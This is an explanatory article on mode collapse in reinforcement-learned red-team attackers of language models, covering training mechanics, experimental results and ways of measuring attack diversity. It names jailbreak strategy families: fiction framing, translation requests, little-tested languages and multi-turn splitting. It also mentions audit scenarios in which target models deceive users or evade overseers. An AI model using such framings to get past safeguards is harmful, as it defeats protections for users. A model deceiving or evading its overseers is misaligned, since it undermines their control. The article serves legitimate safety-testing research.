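# Mode collapse in reinforcement-learned red-team attackers, and the methods meant to keep their attacks varied

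## What is a reinforcement-learned red-team attacker, and what does it mean for it to collapse?

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails before someone hostile does. When the system is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives), the attacks are prompts. A failure is an answer that the developer did not want the model to give, such as abuse, somebody's private data, or working malware. People first wrote these attacks by hand, and still do, but human testers are expensive, which limits the number and variety of their tests. Researchers have therefore also used language models to write the attacks.

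The attacker is the model that writes the attacks, and the target is the model under test. A reinforcement-learned attacker ("trained attacker" for short) gets extra training in which it attacks a target and receives a score for each attempt. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and raised its attack success rate from 33.89% to 85%. But during this kind of training, an attacker tends to find a few prompts that succeed and keep writing those or close variants, while other attacks that would have worked just as well stop appearing. Researchers call this mode collapse.

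### One step of training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs rather than showing it correct answers. The model produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

In the setup of Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA, the attacker receives an instruction that names a goal, such as getting the target to produce insults, and writes a prompt. The target answers the prompt. A judge, also a language model, checks the answer against five yes/no questions to decide whether the target failed. The attacker's reward is 1.0 if the attack worked, 0 if it did not, and −0.2 if its output is so garbled that the software cannot find an attack in it. The algorithm then updates the attacker's weights, leaving the target's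 unchanged, and the next batch begins. The loop needs only the target's answers, so it would also run against a model available only through a paid interface.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trains its attacker with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the same algorithm the NVIDIA group used. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each harmful request, and each attack scores 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 work, the average is 0.25, and each success comes out at about +1.7 and each failure at about −0.6. The update then raises the probability of the four successful attacks, word by word, and lowers the probability of the other twelve. If all 16 work, or none does, every score equals the average and the group contributes nothing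 to the update. Early in Tava's runs, only 39% of groups contained both successes and failures, against 89% by the end. Each update used 1,536 new attacks, 16 for each of 96 requests, and each run made 24 updates.

Nothing in that arithmetic looks at whether the four successes resemble one another.

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that draw an answer the judge counts as a failure. Most papers lead with this number, but it depends heavily on which goals the researchers test and which judge they use. The 85% above is for goals the attacker had trained on. On goals that Padmakumar and colleagues held back from training and scored with hand-written detectors, the same attacker reached 29.35%, up from 20.87% before training. These figures also come from single runs.

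### The policy, and the leash on it

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. A language model is already a policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. So an attacker amounts to a probability distribution over prompts, from which testers draw hundreds or thousands of times. Collapse is a property of that distribution, so testers can't detect it from a single prompt, however good.

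Left alone, training would let the distribution drift wherever the reward led, gibberish included. Most setups therefore add a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another). Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the training goal as maximising the average of

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

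where R(y) is the reward for the target's answer y, π is the attacker, π_ref is the reference model (here the one that the attacker started as), and β is a weight that the researcher picks. The KL term is the average, over the prompts the attacker now writes, of the logarithm of π divided by π_ref. A prompt that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes log 10, about 2.3, before the weighting. Piling probability onto one favourite prompt thus gets more expensive the further it goes. The leash has a cost, since an attacker on a short one stays close to a model that may not be much good at attacking.

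### What collapse looks like

Definitions of mode collapse differ in how narrow the attacks must become. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses the term for an attacker that puts high probability on a single successful prompt and writes little else. *PIPETTE* (2026) studies attackers that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. It describes a looser notion, "strategy-level mode collapse", in which the wording keeps changing but the attacker uses only a few strategies. This kind of collapse is much harder to notice because the output looks varied when skimmed.

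Suppose an attacker is trained to get an assistant to give out a dangerous recipe. After training, it writes 1,000 prompts, and 900 of them work. No two are identical, but they all reword a single request, which asks for the recipe as part of a short story, with changes to details such as the characters, town and weather. The assistant would also have given out the recipe if asked in a language its developers had hardly tested, or through a request spread over several harmless-looking messages, but the attacker no longer tries either. Attacks that share a strategy, whatever their wording, form an attack family. This attacker has a success rate of 90%, but its coverage (how many of the distinct ways to make the assistant fail it has found) is one family out of three.

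Strategies are hard to count automatically, so researchers usually measure how much attacks differ in meaning instead. An encoder model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is near 0 for close paraphrases and larger for texts with less in common. This measure is rough and imperfect, but researchers can track it during training.

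Tava tracked the spread of an attacker's attacks during training. He took eight attacks for each of 26 requests, averaged the distance over all pairs of attacks on the same request, and compared the result with that of the untrained attacker. At the end of three training runs, the attacker kept 63%, 61% and 63% of its original spread, while its success rate against the original target rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the spread first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, so a researcher who stopped after a few updates would have reported that the attacks were becoming more varied.

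That is decent evidence of narrowing and weaker evidence of anything more severe, since an attacker that loses a bit over a third of its spread is still far from repeating a single prompt. Tava tested one attacker model with one kind of reward. He also decided when to stop based partly on interim diversity figures and partly on budget, which makes the confidence intervals less reliable than they look.

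Padmakumar and colleagues saw an even milder loss. Successful attacks from the untrained model were only slightly more varied than those from the best of the trained attackers, and among the trained attackers, the more successful also tended to be the more varied. Their attacker worked from a pool of 36,220 instructions, each with a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise it, which probably helped keep the attacks varied. The severity of collapse therefore depends a lot on the setup.

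### Why a tester should care

A tester wants a list of the target's failures, and nine hundred successful attacks from one family add only one entry to it. Hong and colleagues point out that a target tested against only a narrow set of attacks has not been thoroughly evaluated, however many of those attacks succeeded. Collapse can narrow the kinds of harm an attacker elicits as well as the kinds of trick it uses. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker rewarded by a general content-safety classifier may end up eliciting only profanity, even though the classifier could have recognised many other failures.

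The second reason concerns patching, in which developers train the target on the attacks that got through. In Tava's experiment, this training took place between attacker updates. Each successful attack became an example that taught the target to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer, with at most 64 such examples per round. If all 64 are short stories about the recipe, the target learns to refuse short stories about the recipe. The attacker's success rate then falls, which looks like progress, but an outsider can still get through as easily as before by using the little-tested language.

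A narrow attacker can still be useful. Someone worried about one particular harm may well prefer an attacker that concentrates on it, and some testing is meant to imitate a determined adversary, who has no interest in variety for its own sake. The problem arises when people treat a high success rate as evidence that the testing was broad.

### Where the method came from

The loop goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022), in which one language model wrote test questions for another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller classifier flagged offensive replies. The paper compared four ways of generating questions.

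Zero-shot generation gave the attacker only a one-line instruction. It produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply, and most of those 18,444 were quite innocent. Few-shot generation added five of the earlier questions to the instruction as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. This raised the success rate and kept about the same variety. Supervised learning trained the attacker for one pass on the questions that had worked. It succeeded about as often as the few-shot method, with less variety. Reinforcement learning started from that supervised model and rewarded it for drawing offensive replies. With the weakest KL penalty tried, more than 40% of its questions drew them, but most of its questions had converged on one pattern.

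Perez and colleagues anticipated this and included the KL penalty to keep the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward question. With a stronger penalty, the attacker was about as effective and as varied as the paid human adversaries whose questions they used for comparison, and no method was best on both measures.

The experiment's measurements of language models are out of date. The chatbot was a raw model with a written preamble to guide its behavior, and its 3.7% failure rate on small talk is weak evidence about systems that have since had years of safety training. The procedure and the trade-off between success and variety have lasted. Google DeepMind (2022) already listed harms besides offensive language, namely leaks of training data, output containing real people's contact details, unfair treatment of some groups, and conversations that turned nasty over time.

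### The prompted auditor

Zero-shot and few-shot generation don't change the attacker's weights, which in 2022 meant that the attacks were weak. Models that follow instructions have improved greatly since then, and a second way to automate red-teaming is now to give a brief to a capable general model, called a prompted auditor, and let it carry out the work.

The best-known tool of this kind is *Petri* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a few plain-English sentences that describe a scenario and what to look for. The auditor then invents a user, writes the target's standing instructions, makes up tools and their results, and holds a conversation with the target. If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript afterwards. The first release came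 with 111 seeds, which Anthropic tried on 14 models, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that the tool has since passed to an independent nonprofit, and that Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Both kinds of system could be called attackers, but only a trained attacker's weights change in response to its successes. When Petri's auditor behaved badly, its developers read the transcripts and rewrote its instructions, leaving its weights unchanged. Strictly speaking, an auditor therefore cannot undergo the collapse described above, which happens when rewards for successful attacks update the weights. It can still repeat itself because of the training it had before it was used as an auditor.

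Trained attackers are also smaller than auditors, usually small enough for a research group to train: 14 billion parameters for Tava, about 8 billion for Padmakumar and colleagues, and 137 million for Hong and colleagues. Auditors are typically among the most capable models on sale.

Most of the expense of a trained attacker therefore comes before it is used, and running it afterward is cheap. Padmakumar and colleagues needed about 15 hours on two machines, each with eight high-end graphics processors, for every pass through their training data. An auditor needs no training budget, but each audit costs money. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a full run, with more than 170 seeds and up to 30 conversation turns per seed, as taking a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", meaning fees to the companies that host the models.

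The two kinds of system also tend to look for different failures. The trained attackers described here mostly write single messages meant to extract forbidden content. Petri's seeds mostly set up longer situations in which a target might deceive its user, evade its overseers or go along with someone's harmful plan. Their success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

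## Why does reinforcement learning settle on a few attacks?

A trained attacker can end up narrow, relying on a few attacks, for two reasons. The attacker that scores highest on the training goal may itself be narrow, so even perfect training would produce a narrow attacker. Alternatively, the training procedure may lose good attacks by accident, even when a broad attacker would have scored just as well. The right repair depends on the cause, because a better goal helps little if training doesn't find the attacker that scores best on it.

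### The attacker that scores best

The simplest goal is to maximise the average reward, leaving out the KL penalty for now. Suppose attacks from family A work 90% of the time and attacks from family B 80% of the time, so their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.8. Writing any attacks from B would pull the attacker's average below 0.9, so the best attacker writes only A, even though B usually works. The same reasoning applies inside family A. If one wording scores slightly higher than the rest, the best attacker writes that wording every time. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, note that most reinforcement learning algorithms concentrate probability on the highest-reward outputs, and often produce an attacker that writes a single prompt.

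The KL penalty changes the answer. The goal becomes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, and exactly one attacker maximises it:

p(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, p_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model writes it, r(x) is its average reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalised score of any attacker q simplifies to β·log Z − β·KL(q ‖ p). Z is the same for every attacker, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so no attacker scores higher than p.

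In other words, the best attacker is the reference model with each prompt's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. When β is small, modest differences in reward turn into enormous differences in probability. Suppose the reference model writes A 1% of the time, B 1% of the time, and harmless text that never works the other 98%. The best attacker then looks like this:

| β | Family A | Family B | Harmless text | Average reward |
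|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 4.5% | 89.9% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0.87 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0% | 0.90 |

At β = 0.5 the attacker is varied but nearly useless. At 0.1 it is effective and still writes B often. Lowering β to 0.02 raises the average reward only from 0.87 to 0.90 and eliminates nearly all of B. A researcher who tuned β by success rate alone would still choose 0.02.

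Even at β = 0.1, where the mixture scores highest, the penalised goal only weakly discourages collapse. An attacker that wrote only A, in the reference model's proportions, would score 0.44, against 0.47 for the best mixture. Noise in training can easily outweigh a gap that small.

The formula also shows that if A and B had equal rewards, they would keep their odds from the reference model, whatever the value of β. B starts level with A, so it would stay as likely as A. But a third family that worked as well as A and had a reference probability of one in a million would stay ten thousand times rarer than A at every β. The penalty keeps the attacker close to the reference model, whose attacks may not have been varied to begin with.

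Perez and colleagues ran something close to this sweep in 2022. They gave the KL penalty a weight α and the reinforcement learning term a weight 1 − α, and tried α = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, which correspond to β of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. As the penalty weakened, the share of questions that drew an offensive reply rose from 14% to 28% to 42%. The share of three-word sequences in the questions that were unique fell from 60% to 33% to 23%, compared with 71% for the untrained attacker. At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which the chatbot answered badly.

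Cutting the penalty's relative weight by about a third tripled the success rate and removed most of the variety. A steep response like that is expected from the exponential in the formula. The reward probably made it steeper still. It was −log(1 − s), where s is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, which widens the gap between questions scored 0.8 and 0.9 from 0.1 to about 0.7. However, the sweep can't isolate the goal as the cause, since a weaker penalty also leaves more room for chance events in training.

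### Training on its own output

Most of the theory about those accidents comes from research on models that solve problems with checkable answers. A problem with several correct solutions is analogous to a target with several weaknesses.

An attacker in training learns only from attacks that it wrote itself. The analysis in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the fact that if the attacker writes a certain attack with probability π, a batch of K attacks contains it K·π times on average. Each of Tava's training runs produced 36,864 attacks, so a family that the attacker wrote one time in ten thousand would have appeared three or four times in a whole run, and one that it wrote one time in a million would probably never have appeared. The algorithm computes its update from the scores of the attacks in the batch, so a family that never appears gets no credit, however well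 it would have worked.

The probability of an attack that was not sampled still changes, but only as a side effect. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of attacks that succeeded slightly lowers all the others, and lowering the probability of attacks that failed slightly raises them. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) varied the balance between these two updates while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO. The randomness of the model's output fell fastest when credit for correct answers dominated. Reducing that credit encouraged the model to try correct solutions it had not yet sampled, but risked a breakdown in the later stages of training. The paper also found that GRPO made a model's existing correct solutions more frequent without leading it to solutions that the original model could not have sampled.

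The more surprising result is that training can discard an attack that appears regularly and works every time. Picture a toy attacker with three kinds of output: requests disguised as fiction, requests disguised as translation, and failures. It keeps one adjustable score for each kind and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. It begins by writing fiction 10% of the time, translation 5% and failures 85%. Both disguises always succeed, so neither is better than the other. Plain reinforcement learning changes each score, on average, in proportion to

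(probability of that kind) × (its reward − the average reward).

The average reward is 0.15, so the push on fiction is 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 and the push on translation is 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. Fiction gets twice the push only because it turns up twice as often, and the push makes it turn up more often still. If the attacker follows these average updates in small steps, fiction makes up 34% of the output and translation 11% by the time failures have shrunk to 54%. When failures reach 4%, fiction is at 88% and translation at 8%. The odds between these two equally good attacks have gone from 2 to 1 to 11 to 1, whereas the KL-penalised optimum would have kept them at 2 to 1.

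GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. In large groups, this changes how fast the attacker moves along this path but not where it ends up. The division keeps the attacker changing late in training, when updates without it would fade. If 15 of 16 attacks work, each success scores only about +0.26, while the single failure scores −3.9.

An attacker can collapse even if it starts out using its attacks equally often. Suppose it writes fiction and translation attacks at the same rate, and eight attacks in a group succeed. The chance of an exact four-four split is only 27%. Otherwise, one type gets more credit by luck and appears more often in the next batch. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* reports a simulation of this effect in which a model started out choosing almost evenly among its options. GRPO still ended on one dominant correct answer, while the total probability of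 answering correctly stayed high. The other correct answers became so rare that their expected number per batch fell far below one, so they received almost no training signal and could not recover.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a simplified case, in which a model chooses among several good options and one bad one, with no KL penalty. Under both GRPO and REINFORCE, the older algorithm it builds on, training ends with all the probability on a single good option, provided the bad option's probability starts to fall (it must be below one half). The explanation is something like a random walk. Chance shifts the probabilities from batch to batch, nothing restores the balance, and an option that has dropped out can't return.

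A language model differs from these toy examples because its outputs share weights. An update that favours one crime story also makes other crime stories more likely, which may be why large attackers tend to settle on one framing and vary only the wording. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern at Microsoft in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, for 200 steps against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they left unchanged. The requests came from AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions. About 84% of the trained attacker's attempts on held-out requests succeeded. Nearly all the samples the researchers read presented the request as part of a thriller or a crime novel.

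They attribute the collapse to GRPO, which rewards whatever framing reliably works and does nothing to encourage others. The algorithm compares an attack only with the others written for the same request. If all eight attacks in a group are framed as crime novels and five work, GRPO rewards those five over the other three. The group contains no attack framed as a translation, which could have worked as well. The researchers based their finding of collapse onto one framing on reading samples and did not count strategies, though the examples they print are strikingly alike.

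Bullwinkel and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, but it didn't prevent the narrowing. Part of the reason may be how training applies the penalty. *DiveR-CT* (2024) writes it as β·log(π/π_ref) for each attack. When the attacker has nearly stopped writing an attack, π is smaller than π_ref, so the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. But the attacker receives the bonus only when it writes that attack, so the bonus does less to bring back a family of attacks as the family becomes rarer.

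Narrowing can also spread from requests the attacker has solved to ones it hasn't. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that models gave to each question. After reinforcement learning, models gave fewer different answers even to questions they had never got right, and the drop was larger on those questions than on average. The paper's explanation is that a model first learns to give fewer different answers to the questions it can solve, then does the same on the rest. For an attacker, that would mean losing variety on the requests where no attack has worked yet and variety would help most.

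### Attackers that collapsed completely

The most extreme cases come from small attackers trained with plain rewards. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) normally rewarded its attacker for variety within each batch. Without that reward, the attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts in both of the paper's experiments, one seeking toxic text and the other untrue statements. Some of the prompts for GPT-2-xl, an early OpenAI model, just repeated two or three everyday words.

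Lee and colleagues tested whether such an attacker's prompts also work on models it wasn't trained against. They trained an attacker with REINFORCE on the KL-penalised goal, against Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google. Of 1,024 prompts drawn from the trained attacker, 98.45% succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, averaged over five runs. When they tried the same prompts on ten other models, the success rate was 90.81% on Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 and 0% on the other nine.

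The attacker wrote nearly the same prompt every time, so each new model in effect faced a single test, which explains these all-or-nothing figures. Lee and colleagues also ran a far weaker attacker, an untrained model that saw five example attacks before writing its own. It succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemma-2b-it, but between 8% and 27% of the time on each of the other ten models. An attacker they trained to sample attacks in proportion to their reward also succeeded on all ten. A tester who looked only at success on Gemma-2b-it would have picked the attacker that repeated one prompt, though that prompt failed on almost all the other models.

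The training objective alone probably doesn't explain this collapse. A language model might give a particular twelve-word sentence a probability of around e^−30, so an attacker that always wrote that sentence would incur a penalty of about 30β. With rewards capped at 1, that is worthwhile only if β is below roughly 0.03. Above that, the best attacker would vary its wording among the many versions that work about as well. Either the penalty in this experiment was very weak, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

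### Watching an attacker narrow

Tava followed the process from update to update. He tried to reproduce the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported, using models and data that anyone can download. He also works at Microsoft, so the study isn't quite an outside check. The attacker was again Qwen2.5-14B, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The attacker's instructions did not list strategies to choose from. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.005, a twentieth of Bullwinkel and colleagues' weight).

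Each run had 12 rounds, each with two attacker updates followed by one update that patched the target. Tava made three runs that differed only in their random seed. He measured the attacker's progress against the original, unpatched target so that improvements in the target would not hide improvements in the attacker.

His measure of variety is attack diversity retention (ADR), the ratio of the trained attacker's spread to the untrained attacker's:

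ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where d_b(u) is the average embedding distance between the eight attacks on request b after u updates, and the sums run over the requests. A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter. Because the measure only compares attacks on the same request, an attacker can't score well merely because the requests differ. Tava decided before training to count a run as narrowed only if retention and its whole 95% interval fell below 0.75 while the attacker stayed effective. Effective meant, among other things, that first-try success against the original target had risen by at least ten percentage points.

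All three runs met this standard at the final check, after 24 attacker updates:

| Run | Retention (95% interval) | Retention, matched for length | First-try success, before and after | Share of successes using fiction or hypotheticals, last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 4% → 85% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 0% → 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 0% → 77% | 32% |

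First-try success is the share of the 26 test requests on which the first of the eight attacks worked, so one request changes the figure by almost four percentage points. In each run, the attacks had less spread than the untrained attacker's on at least 22 of the 25 requests that Tava could compare. The share of pairs that were near-copies, which he defined as having a cosine similarity above 0.95, rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%.

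The success rate would not have revealed this narrowing. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how narrowing in mathematics often shows up as a fall in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. In Tava's runs, the equivalent measure, the share of requests on which at least one of eight attacks worked, rose from between 15% and 23% to 100%.

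The decline was not steady. Retention was 1.08, 0.84 and 0.79 after 4 rounds and 0.67, 0.77 and 0.79 after 8 rounds, and none of those six checks met the standard. The early rise in spread lasted eight updates in run 1, plausibly because the attacker was leaving its original habit before it had formed a new one. Retention in that run later climbed from 0.66 back to 0.83 within two updates and then fell again. Retention and first-try success moved in opposite directions in every run, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91, but retention also fell as the number of updates grew, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

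Length complicates the measure because longer texts tend to have smaller embedding distances, even among the untrained attacker's attacks. Training made the attacks longer, to 1.16 times their original length in run 2 and about twice in the other two. Tava therefore also compared pairs of similar length, which removed around a fifth of the measured loss and left retention at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The upper ends of their intervals (0.84, 0.751 and 0.80) are all above 0.75, so no run would have met his standard on these figures, though all three still show a loss. He added this check after fixing the design, and it controls for length imperfectly because his longest length band had no upper limit and most of the late attacks in runs 1 and 3 fell into it.

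Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven families, using software to match each attack to the family whose short description it most resembled in embedding space. Fiction and hypotheticals made up 0% of the untrained attacker's successes and 63% of those in the last three batches of training, pooled over the runs. Requests for the forbidden content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 65% to 16%. The 0% is based on only 20 successes, and fiction and hypotheticals already accounted for 11% to 18% in the first training batch of each run, so their share grew from perhaps a seventh to well over half.

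Pooling the runs hides a large difference between them. Run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in one family, while run 3 ended with four families at 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%. Yet both lost the same amount of spread, so the attacks for each request had become more alike even in run 3, which still used several strategies. Such different mixtures from the same model and training are roughly what chance in the early batches would produce, although three runs are too few to say much about it.

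The switch of families is also evidence about whether the training objective or the training procedure was responsible. Tava's reward was all or nothing and the target's answers were deterministic, so all successful attacks on a request earned the same reward. The KL-penalised optimum then keeps successful attacks in the same proportions as the untrained attacker, which succeeded most often with format changes. This is a rough prediction, since the early successes came mostly from easier requests. The trained attackers moved far from that mixture. The training procedure could have caused this, and so could the patches, which changed what worked against the target during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on fiction against a target that never changed, so patching isn't necessary for that outcome, but their reward was different and more detailed.

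Tava can't determine the cause because he ran only one version of the experiment, with patching, four techniques for stabilising the updates, and a success-only reward all switched on together. He decided to stop after all three intervals had dropped below 0.75 at update 22, so they make the result look somewhat stronger than it is. He never scored the requests he had set aside for a final test, and no person checked the family labels. The judge may also have contributed if it more readily counts an attack as successful when the harmful passage is inside a story. Running the same attacker against a fixed target would at least show how much of the change came from the patches.

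## How is the variety of attacks measured, and when do the measures mislead?

Tava's retention measure compares an attacker with its untrained version, which suits a study of narrowing during training. Most papers compare different attackers with each other, using word overlap, embedding distance, counts of clusters, harm categories, labelled families, and a test in which researchers patch the target against one attacker and then attack it with another. These measures often give conflicting results. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, the attacker that found the most distinct attacks came fourth out of five on embedding distance.

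### Attempts and successes

Before choosing a measure of variety, researchers have to decide which prompts to include. An attacker with no attack training can write a thousand prompts on a thousand subjects, and the target may handle nearly all of them properly. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) tested two weak attackers of this sort. One saw five example attacks before writing its own, and the other was fine-tuned on public collections of harmful prompts. Fewer than 2% of either attacker's prompts drew a harmful answer, averaged over four small open target models. A measure that covers all attempts would credit such attackers for the variety of their failed prompts.

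Hong and colleagues avoid this by measuring variety only among prompts whose answers the judge scores above a threshold, and they repeat the calculation at many thresholds. Averages over successes can still mislead when there are few of them. In one of their experiments, reinforcement learning without a novelty bonus looked highly varied, but few of its prompts passed thresholds of 0.2 or higher, and they don't consider such an attacker effective. Repetition can also distort an average. Suppose attacker A finds twelve unrelated attacks, and attacker B finds the same twelve plus 988 rewordings of one of them. A scores far higher on any average of the differences between attacks, although B found everything that A did.

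Measured variety also depends on when the prompts are sampled. Hong and colleagues measure every prompt that the attacker wrote during training, whereas *Stable-GFlowNet* takes 1,024 prompts from the finished attacker. An attacker that moves from fiction to translation to role-play during training would look varied in its training record but narrow at the end. A developer who wants attacks to patch against can use the whole record, as *PIPETTE* does. Someone who wants to point the finished attacker at a new target needs to know what it writes now.

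### Word overlap

BLEU, a score from machine translation research, measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each prompt in a set this way, using the other prompts as the references, and averages the scores. The average is 0 if no prompts share a sequence and 1 if every sequence recurs in another prompt. Hong and colleagues use sequences of two to five words.

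Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, is good at catching an attacker that fills in a template but poor at catching one that paraphrases. "Write a story about a baker in Rome" and "Write a story about a sailor in Peru" share four of their seven pairs of neighbouring words. "Compose a tale featuring one Roman baker" shares none with the sentence about Rome, although it asks for much the same thing. An attacker trained to lower its Self-BLEU score can therefore do so without any new ideas. *PIPETTE* cites RL-Hammer, an attacker that targets AI agents, as an example. When its developers rewarded it for differences in wording or embedding, it changed letter case and phrasing or put irrelevant text in front, but kept the same strategy.

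Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the size of the set, because each extra prompt gives the others more sequences to match. This makes an attacker with only a few successes look more varied than it is.

### Embedding distance

The mean pairwise embedding distance is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of attacks in a set. An encoder gives paraphrases similar vectors, so an attacker gains less on this measure by rewording. But embeddings reflect both an attack's subject and its strategy without separating them. *PIPETTE* argues that in attacks on AI agents, details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate the comparison, so two attacks that use the same strategy on different tasks can end up far apart.

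The average is also a poor guide to the number of families. Suppose the families have shares s₁, s₂ and so on, attacks within a family are nearly identical, and attacks from different families lie at distance d. The mean distance is then about

d · (1 − Σ sᵢ²)

because Σ sᵢ² is the chance that two attacks drawn at random come from the same family. With d = 0.8 and families of equal size, two families give 0.40, ten give 0.72 and a hundred give 0.79. Finding ninety more families adds only 0.07. One dominant family does much more to the average. An attacker that draws 60% of its successes from one family and spreads the rest evenly over a hundred others scores 0.51, slightly below an attacker with three equal families (0.53).

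Word overlap and embedding distance can also give different results for the same change to an attacker. When Hong and colleagues added an entropy bonus, embedding diversity rose slightly, but self-BLEU diversity, which is based on word overlap, didn't change.

### Counting clusters

A count of clusters at least gives a number of different attacks. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, each trained attacker writes 1,024 prompts, and the target answers each one five times. A prompt succeeds if the judge's average score for the five answers is above 0.5. *Stable-GFlowNet* then groups the successful prompts by greedy clustering at a cosine similarity of 0.7 and counts each cluster as one "unique attack". Greedy clustering usually takes the attacks one by one, puts each into an existing cluster if it is similar enough to that cluster's representative, and otherwise starts a new cluster.

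The paper compares several kinds of attackers. Few-shot prompting uses no reinforcement learning. Jailbreak-R1 is a ready-made attacker with 8 billion parameters that its developers had trained against other models. GFlowNet is a training method meant to make a model sample each attack in proportion to its reward, and Stable-GFlowNet is the paper's own version of it.

| Attacker | Success rate | Clusters at 0.7 | Embedding distance | Self-BLEU | Harm categories |
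|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 2.5% | 21 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 3 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 7 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 4 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 7 |

Few-shot prompting easily beats Stable-GFlowNet on two measures of variety, embedding distance and self-BLEU, but 97% of its attacks fail. Plain reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, had a 91.7% success rate, but its attacks fell into only 3 clusters. The paper gives conflicting results for Rainbow Teaming, a method that keeps an archive of attacks. It reports a 66% success rate in one place and 38 successes out of 1,024, under 4%, in another.

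An attacker can't have more clusters than successes. Jailbreak-R1 had about 75 successes per run and 75 clusters, so nearly every success fell in its own cluster. Stable-GFlowNet had about 950 successes in 134 clusters. It found more clusters in 1,024 attempts, which is an advantage for anyone limited to that many. But we can't tell from this comparison which attacker would have more clusters after ten times as many attempts, because Jailbreak-R1 had hardly begun to repeat itself.

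The number of clusters depends on the chosen threshold of 0.7. A higher threshold splits clusters whose attacks differ only a little, so the count usually rises, up to the number of different successes. The paper reports that most attackers' counts level off early as the threshold rises, while those of GFlowNet and especially Stable-GFlowNet keep climbing, and it takes this as evidence that Stable-GFlowNet covers many distinct subjects. The ceiling explains at least part of the pattern, because Jailbreak-R1 has almost nothing left to split at 0.7. Stable-GFlowNet's extra clusters above 0.7 come from splitting groups of fairly similar attacks, and a lot of rewording would produce such groups too. A lead at low thresholds would be better evidence of breadth.

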